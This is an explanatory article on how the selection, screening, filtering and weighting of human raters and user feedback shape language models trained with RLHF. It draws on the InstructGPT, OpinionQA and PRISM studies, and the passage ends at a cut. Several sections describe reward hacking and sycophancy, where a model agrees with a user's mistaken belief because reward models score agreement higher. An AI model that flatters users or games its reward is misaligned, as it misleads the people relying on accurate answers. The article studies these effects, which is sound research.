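# Whose feedback trains AI models: the choice of raters and the sampling of user feedback

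## How human feedback trains a model, and where selection enters

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of human writing. The model can then continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it reproduces the patterns in that writing whether or not they are accurate, civil or safe. So developers train it again on people's judgments of its answers.

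The people who give those judgments are raters, also called annotators or labelers. Many are paid contractors, while others are volunteers or members of a survey sample. Ordinary users supply judgments too, often without thinking of it that way, because a company can collect their thumbs-up, hearts and clicks, known as user signals, and train on them. Developers can do without human judgments when a program can check an answer, for instance by running code. No such program exists for tone, offensiveness or political balance, so developers have to rely on people's opinions.

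Nobody can ask every person about every question, so someone has to choose the raters and the questions, and decide which of the resulting judgments to keep. The mathematics of the training method shows why these seemingly minor choices can determine how the finished model behaves.

### From a comparison to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. The developer first trains the model on good example answers. Next, the developer has the model write candidate answers to prompts, which are questions or requests like those a user might type. For the prompt "Please suggest a drink", one candidate might recommend coffee and the other tea. A rater picks the better of the two, and that choice is recorded as a preference comparison.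 Developers collect many of these comparisons. The public dataset that Xiao and colleagues used holds 112,000 training examples.

Comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, so the developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a numerical score. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, then

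P(a rater prefers X to Y) = exp(r(X)) / [exp(r(X)) + exp(r(Y))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded picks as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, if a share p of the picks went to X, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

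In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is only an approximation of what raters think, and hard optimisation against it tends to turn up answers that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. What the algorithm maximises is

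average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become than it was at the start, and averages that over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

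where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Training, in other words, reweights the answers the starting model could already give. Good scores multiply an answer's probability and poor scores shrink it, and a small β makes both effects stronger. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but it is the target they aim at.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, most often with a method called direct preference optimisation. Training still depends on the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, gives the implicit reward for an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. This reward is undefined for an answer the starting model never produces.

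### Two groups and one pair of answers

Suppose a prompt has two candidate answers, a formal one (X) and a casual one (Y), and raters come from two groups. Members of group A prefer X 90% of the time, while members of group B prefer it 20% of the time.

If 60% of the raters come from group A, the pooled preference for X is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and the reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about +0.49. If only 30% come from group A, the pooled preference falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, and the gap becomes about −0.36. The gap changes sign only because a different mix of raters was hired, since each group's preferences are the same in both cases.

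If the starting model gives X and Y with equal probability and β is 0.1, training on the first pool's feedback produces a model that answers with X about 99% of the time, compared with about 3% for the second pool.

The jump from 62% to 99% comes from the exponential. Dividing the reward gap by β is the same as raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Odds of 62 to 38 are about 1.63 to 1. When β is 0.1, these odds are raised to the tenth power, so the trained model produces X roughly 134 times as often as the alternative. The table gives the share of X in the model's output for several penalty strengths, including the three that Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments (1, 0.5 and 0.1).

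| Penalty β | Share of X with 60% group A | Share of X with 30% group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 3% |
| none | 100% | 0% |

Even a slim majority can produce the result in the bottom row. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of raters prefer one answer. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give that answer every time, so the answer preferred by the other 49% never appears. The top row is the exception, because the model's output matches the raters' shares when β is exactly 1 and the starting model favors neither answer.

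Starting models usually do have leanings. If X begins at 1% instead of 50%, the same odds of 134 to 1 raise it only to about 57%. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small open models, the starting probabilities within a pair were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length partly explains this, since each extra word multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. The penalty preserves the starting model's leanings, so a strong enough leaning can outweigh the raters' preferences. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears, even if the reward model has recorded everyone's preferences perfectly.

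Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety. If 62% of raters prefer X, the ideal trained model would then give X 62% of the time. In their tests, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% to 41%, depending on the model. The 62% itself still depends on how many raters came from each group.

### When a trait spreads

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a developer usually cares about some trait that many answers share, such as formality, length or flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about such traits. Give each answer a number for how strongly it shows the trait. Then, for any prompt and for the ideal trained model,

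change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, exp(reward / β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own answers. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their version looks slightly different.) A trait grows in training exactly when the answers that show it also tend to carry high exponentiated reward. The two-group example is a special case. Score X as 1 and Y as 0, put in the 60% pool, and the formula gives an increase of 49 percentage points, from 50% to 99%.

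Under light training, the trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Under heavy training, the average scores can be a poor guide, because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest scores. A few flattering answers with exceptional scores can make flattery spread even if the typical flattering answer scores badly. Under either, a trait's frequency will hardly change if the starting model almost never or almost always shows it, because there is little variation to select from.

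Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Whether the reward model favors a trait depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait, taken across pairs in which only one answer has it. A trait can win most of these pairs and still have a negative average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, where the flattery is grotesque. The first nine pairs add about 3.6 to the total log-odds and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the reward model ends up slightly against flattery. A few judgments on which raters nearly all agree can outweigh many on which they lean slightly one way, so dropping or adding a few such pairs can reverse the direction of training.

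To see how often the condition holds, they looked at sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average than those that corrected. They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The scored replies were generated specifically to agree or correct, and picking the best of several answers is a simpler procedure than full reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better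 evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a commercial product. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, extends this kind of analysis from human preferences to reinforcement learning in general. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

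### Where selection enters

Curation covers every deliberate choice about which raters, prompts, answers and judgments enter the training data, and how much weight each gets. Some selection also happens without anyone deciding on it. Selection of either kind can occur at six points in the pipeline.

Selection enters most obviously in the choice of raters. The result in the two-group example depended only on who rated, but the rater's relation to the prompt may matter as much as the rater's background. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour the reply that shares it. Nearly all user feedback comes from the person who wrote the prompt. No study has yet tested the conjecture directly.

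The choice of prompts also matters, because if none of them covers a subject, the reward model has to extrapolate from subjects that raters did see. The candidate answers limit the feedback too, since raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Mathematically, only a comparison between a formal and a casual answer bears directly on the relative reward of formality. If both candidates are formal, the data won't show group B's dislike of formality, however many of its members take part.

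When feedback comes from user signals, the result also depends on who responds. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, 300 in group A and 700 in group B, and 41% of them would prefer X to Y if everyone compared the two. If 20% of group A and 5% of group B leave a reaction, the company receives 60 judgments from A and 35 from B. About 64% of those judgments favour X, because group A responds at four times the rate of group B.

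After collecting ratings, developers often remove raters whose judgments look unreliable, and they can easily mistake disagreement with other raters for unreliability. In the pool with 60% from group A, members of A agree with the majority answer 90% of the time and members of B 20% of the time. Given enough prompts of this kind, a rule that drops anyone who agrees with the majority less than half the time would remove almost all of group B. The pooled preference for X would rise from 62% towards 90%, and the data would look cleaner because the remaining raters agree more often.

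Weighting is the last point where selection enters. A developer who combines paid comparisons with thumbs-up data has to decide how much each source should count, and the same applies to groups of raters. In the earlier example, where the pooled preference was 60%, counting each judgment from group B twice lowers it to 50% and reduces the reward gap to zero.

### Selection bias, missing judgments and feedback loops

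Selection bias is the error that arises when the judgments a developer collects differ systematically from those of the population the developer wants to know about. Unlike random error, it does not shrink when the developer collects more data in the same way. For the 1,000-user product above, the figure would still be 64% with a million users.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the arithmetic for a less familiar case, where raters' working conditions cause the skew. Suppose distressing material or exhaustion affects a fifth of all judgments and makes a certain kind of answer 15 percentage points more popular in those. The pooled preference moves by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap by about 0.12. With β at 0.1, this small shift is enough to make the model give that kind of answer about 77% of the time instead of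 50%. If raters also share an employer and a schedule, their errors may be correlated, and the pool then carries less information than its size suggests. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, it carries about as much information as 48 independent people. All of these inputs are illustrative. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured such a shift among the raters who train language models.

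Judgments are "missing not at random" when the chance of recording a judgment depends on what that judgment would have been. In the earlier population, 41% prefer X, so if 2,000 members form an opinion, 820 favor X and 1,180 favor Y. If 10% of those who prefer X say so but only 5% of those who prefer Y do, the company logs 82 judgments for X and 59 for Y, a 58% majority for the less popular answer. This is harder to repair than a difference in how often the two groups respond, which the company could correct by weighting each group to its true share of users. Here the same correction still leaves X at about 52%, because within each group the people who responded are not typical of those who didn't. Dividing each judgment by its propensity, the probability that it gets recorded, would work, since it turns 82 back into 820 and 59 into 1,180. Search engineers weight clicks on the same principle,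 but this requires knowing the propensities.

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the feedback it is next trained on. Once training on the 60% pool has produced a model that gives answer X 99% of the time, users rarely see Y, so new comparisons between the two become scarce. Users who dislike X may leave, which would raise group A's share of the next round of feedback. Even if the users stay the same, a developer who starts again from the trained model and applies the same reward multiplies the odds of X over Y a second time, from 134 to 1 to about 18,000 to 1.

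### What the raters are for

"Bias" in these definitions always means bias relative to some population, which the mathematics does not specify. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right population depends on why the raters' judgments should count. He distinguishes three roles for raters, each of which calls for different people.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. A good rater predicts what the designers would have said, and the designers lose nothing by overruling a rater who gets it wrong. The right sample consists of people who agree with the designers. If the designers like a formal tone, they should hire from group A, and for this role it doesn't matter that the pool does not resemble the public.

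Raters may instead provide evidence, giving designers reason to believe something they did not already know. Who the raters should be depends on the question. For a question such as whether a medication dose is correct, they should have the relevant expertise, and the developer may reasonably exclude everyone else. For a question such as whether a community finds a word offensive, the default is a representative sample, which matches the community on stated characteristics. Coyne distinguishes representativeness from diversity. A group that makes up 2% of the population gets two seats on a representative panel of a hundred, which may be too few to notice a harm that falls mainly on its members. To find the harms an answer can do, a developer needs a wide range of raters more than a proportional sample.

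The third role is authority. Like a small legislature, raters in this role make decisions that bind the developer because of whom the raters represent, whether or not the decisions are correct. Coyne thinks this fits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a model should take a stance in a political controversy. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but on his account a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the company consents to be bound. He argues that raters can have authority over a company even if they answer to it, since governments routinely create agencies that operate at arm's length from them. The comparison holds only to the extent that the company is willing to leave the results alone. Coyne warns that a developer who advertises public input while keeping control of the outcome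 shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power.

What counts as good data also depends on the raters' role. Agreement among raters is a sensible check on quality when they are extending the designers' views or reporting facts. It is a poor check when they represent a divided public, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record. For evidence about a community's views, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage and not just the majority verdict. The two-group example suggests that this is necessary but not enough. Even if a perfectly representative sample leads the reward model to learn the 62% figure, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty will still turn it into 99%. Majority rule is easier to defend when raters have authority, although Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt it even then.

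Coyne concludes that no one pool of raters can be right for tone, dosages, slurs and elections, all of which a single model has to handle, and recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. Mixing the roles within one pipeline can defeat its purpose, as when a developer recruits raters to learn a community's standards and then removes those who disagree with the staff. Separate pipelines cost more to run, and they leave open how much each should count when two conflict. Coyne says this too should be settled by the designers, by evidence or by a representative body.

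## InstructGPT: paid raters chosen for agreement

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, often failed to do what a user asked. OpenAI then used RLHF to turn it into InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose its raters, what it asked of them and how much they agreed.

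OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Most earlier work of this kind had asked raters to compare summaries, but these contractors would judge answers to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, some of it toxic, sexual or political. OpenAI tested candidates to find people who would notice harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

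### The screening test

The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, marking anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate flagged the same text. They also had candidates rank several answers to a customer's prompt and compared the rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to assemble a team that covered a broad range of topics and groups.

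The researchers looked for a writing grade of 6 and at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement. After hiring the contractors, they kept steering them with detailed instructions and a shared chat room for hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the result: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

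Each contractor had a lot of influence on the reward model, which learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Split evenly among 40 contractors, that would be more than 800 prompts each. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of the comparisons, so disagreements between contractors were rarely visible in the data.

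### How well the raters agreed

The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers had agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To meet a 75% cutoff, candidates therefore had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers had agreed with one another on a narrower task.

OpenAI also hired a second set of raters from the same suppliers without testing them, and did not use their judgments for training. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, somewhat more than the screened contractors did. On this measure, screening did not make the contractors more alike than unscreened raters from the same suppliers.

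The untested raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did, and for the largest models OpenAI's raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. This shows that the improvement was not limited to the people who supplied the training data. But the comparison was easy, because GPT-3 often missed the point of a request, and people with very different tastes can agree that an answer should address the question.

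In a harder test, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and had it predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So they had mostly learned preferences the contractors shared rather than individual quirks. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the small drop is little evidence of how well a reward model would predict the choices of people who had failed the screening test.

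OpenAI knew only roughly who its contractors were. Nineteen of them, about half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. With so few respondents, one person changes a figure by about 5 percentage points, and those who didn't answer may have been different.

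### What selecting for agreement does to the pool

If the researchers in the earlier two-group example always prefer the formal answer, a 75% agreement cutoff admits group A (90% agreement) and rejects group B (20%). Rejected candidates, unlike raters removed after data collection, leave no judgments, so nobody can later measure what excluding them changed.

The same thing can happen with offensive speech. A candidate who knows that a phrase is an insult in their own community loses marks if the researchers thought it was harmless, just as a careless candidate would.

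None of this is a fault if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, which is how Coyne classifies InstructGPT. He contrasts it with a project that Anthropic described the same year. Anthropic chose its raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not filter them by agreement, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Coyne also finds the InstructGPT design inconsistent in places. The researchers asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood. This makes sense if raters are meant to tell the researchers something new, but the agreement test penalises them for doing so. The researchers also told contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standard to apply. A contractor could reasonably have followed company policy, personal judgement or the views of the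 wider community.

### Whose opinions the trained models express

A year later, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers with American public opinion. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of thousands of respondents, broken down into 60 demographic groups. The study covered nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, trained only on internet text, and others had been trained further on human feedback.

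For each question, Santurkar and colleagues took the probability that the model gave to each option and compared this distribution with the distribution of human answers. The score for a question is

similarity = 1 − (distance between the distributions) / (number of options − 1)

and they averaged it over all questions. The distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every respondent picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0. The table gives results for a base model and a feedback-trained model from each company.

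| Group | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 feedback-trained (j1-grande-v2-beta) | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI feedback-trained (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.708 |

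OpenAI's base model came closest to moderates and low earners, while its feedback-trained model came closest to liberals and high earners. The feedback-trained model was further than the base model from every group in the table, but closeness fell about twice as much for very conservative respondents (0.111) as for liberals (0.053). AI21's feedback-trained model moved slightly in the same political direction but still matched low earners best, so feedback training evidently need not produce a shift as large as OpenAI's.

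The general drop is probably due largely to how concentrated the model's answers were. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. No demographic group is that united, so a model with such concentrated answers scores worse even against a group whose majority view it matches. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers on contentious topics resembled the most common opinion among liberals and moderates, without the minority views that those groups also hold. We would expect this if optimisation had turned modest majorities among raters into near-certainties, as the formula for RLHF predicts.

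Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the contractors in the InstructGPT survey. They match well on education, but the survey didn't cover politics or income, so the match can't be checked for those. Most of the contractors who answered weren't American, so it is also hard to place them on an American liberal-conservative scale. The absence of older contractors is weaker evidence of the raters' influence than it looks, because all nine models represented people over 65 poorly, including those never trained on rater feedback.

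### Whose opinions reward models reward

A reward model comes between the raters' judgments and the language model's opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models directly. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, then converted the scores into a distribution with the same exponential formula that links scores to choices in training. Elle compared these distributions with those of 60 demographic groups on 493 of the OpinionQA questions, and ran a similar test on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots.

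How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, similarity to all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of groups by how closely a model matched them varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education.

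These reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and those earning under $30,000 also ranked high. This ranking is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for text-davinci-003, and much closer to their results for base models. The method may partly explain this result. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options produces a nearly even distribution, which will resemble the answers of whichever groups are most divided.

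Another part may be inherited, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings, so the same raters can produce reward models with different values.

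Neither opinion study can show how the choice of raters affected the models. OpenAI's later models differed from davinci in their base model and training data as well as in the feedback they received, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters and datasets behind OpenAI's production systems are not public. Elle's seven reward models also came from different developers.

Instructions and prompts matter too. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore have ranked the same answers differently at the two stages. The prompts came largely from customers admitted from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Isolating the raters' contribution would take an experiment that varied only the raters.

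### Filtering raters after collection

Developers can also narrow the pool of raters after collecting their judgments. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgments are not preferences, because people with no opinion on a question will usually answer it anyway. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

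Some of the contradictions are hard to interpret as opinions. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of PluriHarms prompts they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

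Their filtering experiment used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio. They simulated small rating teams by repeatedly drawing five people, either from all raters or from only one half, and recorded whether a majority scored each prompt as harmful (above 50).

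They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results point to smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, with the more consistent raters giving higher harm scores. Removing the inconsistent half moves the average of the whole pool by half that gap, or about 6.6 points. Seventeen verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%, and the published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150).

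PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, because Li and colleagues selected for them. Verdicts on such prompts flip easily, and even removing half the raters at random would flip some. The effect would probably be smaller on a more ordinary mix of prompts.

This kind of filter seems to remove both noise and viewpoints. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous. A rater might give 5 to a question about deleting one's own browsing history and 95 to a request for help tracking a former partner's phone. This rater has told the two apart, but the wide spread raises their inconsistency score for privacy. Someone who gives every privacy prompt an 80 looks perfectly consistent. The measure therefore favours people who treat a whole subject as off limits, which may be one reason the "consistent" half was stricter.

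Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so the filter does not single out a demographic group. But the raters with high ratios were markedly more permissive (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65), so filtering removes many of the people who object least to borderline requests. A developer who checked only the pool's demographic balance before and after filtering would see little change and could miss the shift in opinion. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would probably be stricter, though Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one and leave open whether filtering improves the result.

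Asking raters the same question twice is a safer way to find noise. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Someone with unusual but settled views passes this check, but might have failed InstructGPT's agreement test. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will also pass. The check would also miss the effect of working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise if a rater was under the same strain both times.

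## PRISM and group-by-group training: does a rater's background matter?

Researchers need to know who gave each judgment to find out whether raters' backgrounds change a model, and few public datasets record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater, so researchers can change the mix of raters after the ratings are collected and see what difference that makes.

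### Who took part

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model, and 1,396 of them then had 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant, and two about something that divides people in the participant's community or country.

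Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

For the UK and the US, Prolific supplied samples matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, with a quota of at least 300 people each. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most active workers would not dominate. PRISM still leans white, Western and educated, partly because the two census-matched samples add so many British and American participants. All participants also spoke English, were signed up to Prolific and chose to take the job, and matching on age, ethnicity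 and gender does not correct for this.

### What people asked and which models they liked

Participants' backgrounds predicted a little of what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each one. About 11% of these associations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and people born in the US asked about abortion more than those born anywhere else. When raters write their own prompts, their backgrounds therefore also affect which subjects a reward model learns about.

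Even when two or more participants received exactly the same answer to the same prompt, which happened in 40 cases, their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and got "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores from 21 to 100. When one participant happened to receive identical answers from different models, the scores differed by only about 6 points, but this overstates people's consistency because the duplicates usually appeared together on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people in PRISM can contradict themselves badly on separate occasions. Some of the 35-point gap is therefore noise, and some may come from differences in how people use the slider.

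Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models. Their method imagines someone who starts with one model, is repeatedly offered another at random, and switches with a probability equal to the share of contests between the two that the new model wins. Over many rounds, this person spends most of their time with the models that people prefer. The ranking depended on the subject. The small open model Zephyr did well on controversial topics but not in free conversation, while the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. The ranking also depended on where participants were from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the US than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But random samples of 100 participants were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance.

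Kirk and colleagues got a different ranking when they applied the same method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, while Zephyr and other open models did better. Both the raters and the conversations differed. Arena's prompts lean towards coding and practical tasks, whereas PRISM steered people towards values and controversies and told the models to keep their answers under 50 words. PRISM participants also gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which controversial questions tend to provoke. Refusals, formatting and length together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so most of the difference between the two rankings remains unexplained.

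### Letting a small group choose for everyone

The third PRISM case study changes only the raters. Kirk and colleagues imagined a small panel "in the seat of power" that picks one model for a whole population. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample, and other panels of 100 containing only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model its members had rated highest on average.

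They then looked at how other people had rated the chosen model, first across the whole sample and then separately among people who were not men, people who were not white and people under 45. They measured the model's average score and how often people rated it highest when it was among the four models they saw. They repeated the draw many times to get a spread of outcomes for each kind of panel, and ran the whole experiment separately for the UK and the US.

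To compare the spreads, Kirk and colleagues used first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of panel dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any score you might set as a target. Suppose large panels pick a model averaging 65 or more in 95% of draws and 70 or more in 60%, while small panels do so in 85% and 40%. If the large panels also do at least as well at every other target, they dominate. In symbols, panel type A dominates type B if

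F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every score t

where F(t) is the chance of an outcome no higher than t. This is a stricter test than comparing averages, because a method with a better average can still carry a greater risk of a very bad result.

Larger panels appeared to dominate smaller ones, and smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that other people liked less. For the US population as a whole, representative panels of 100 dominated panels of 100 men. Drawing a panel from one group tended to worsen the outcome for people outside it. Kirk and colleagues give the male and white panels as examples and draw no separate conclusion about the panels of people aged 45 and over.

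The white panels also appeared to dominate representative panels for the population as a whole, while leaving non-white people worse off. This can happen when one group is a large majority, because its gains can outweigh everyone else's losses in the population average. For example, if 70% of people are white, and the white panels' choice raises white people's scores by 2 points and lowers everyone else's by 3, the average still rises by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points.

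Even so, a large enough representative panel would always find the model with the highest average rating, and an all-white panel could at best match it. Any advantage on average rating must therefore come from the noise in panels of 100. With six conversations per person and four answers per opening message, a panel that size supplies at most 2,400 ratings, or about 114 per model. Panels of white people would make fewer mistakes if their favourites happened to stand out more clearly. A bigger representative panel should remove that advantage, but it would still choose by the population average, on which a small minority has little influence.

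No model in the US sample ranked first more than 45% of the time it was shown. With four answers to choose from, chance would give 25%, so people had a clear favourite. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The 45% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model whose answers vary in quality would sometimes lose even if everyone had the same taste.

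The experiment also provides little evidence about training, because the panels chose among finished models. Training on a panel's ratings could move a model much further from what other people want, or closer to it. If the 21 models gave similar answers, the ratings could not show a preference for something no model offered.

### Training on one group's labels

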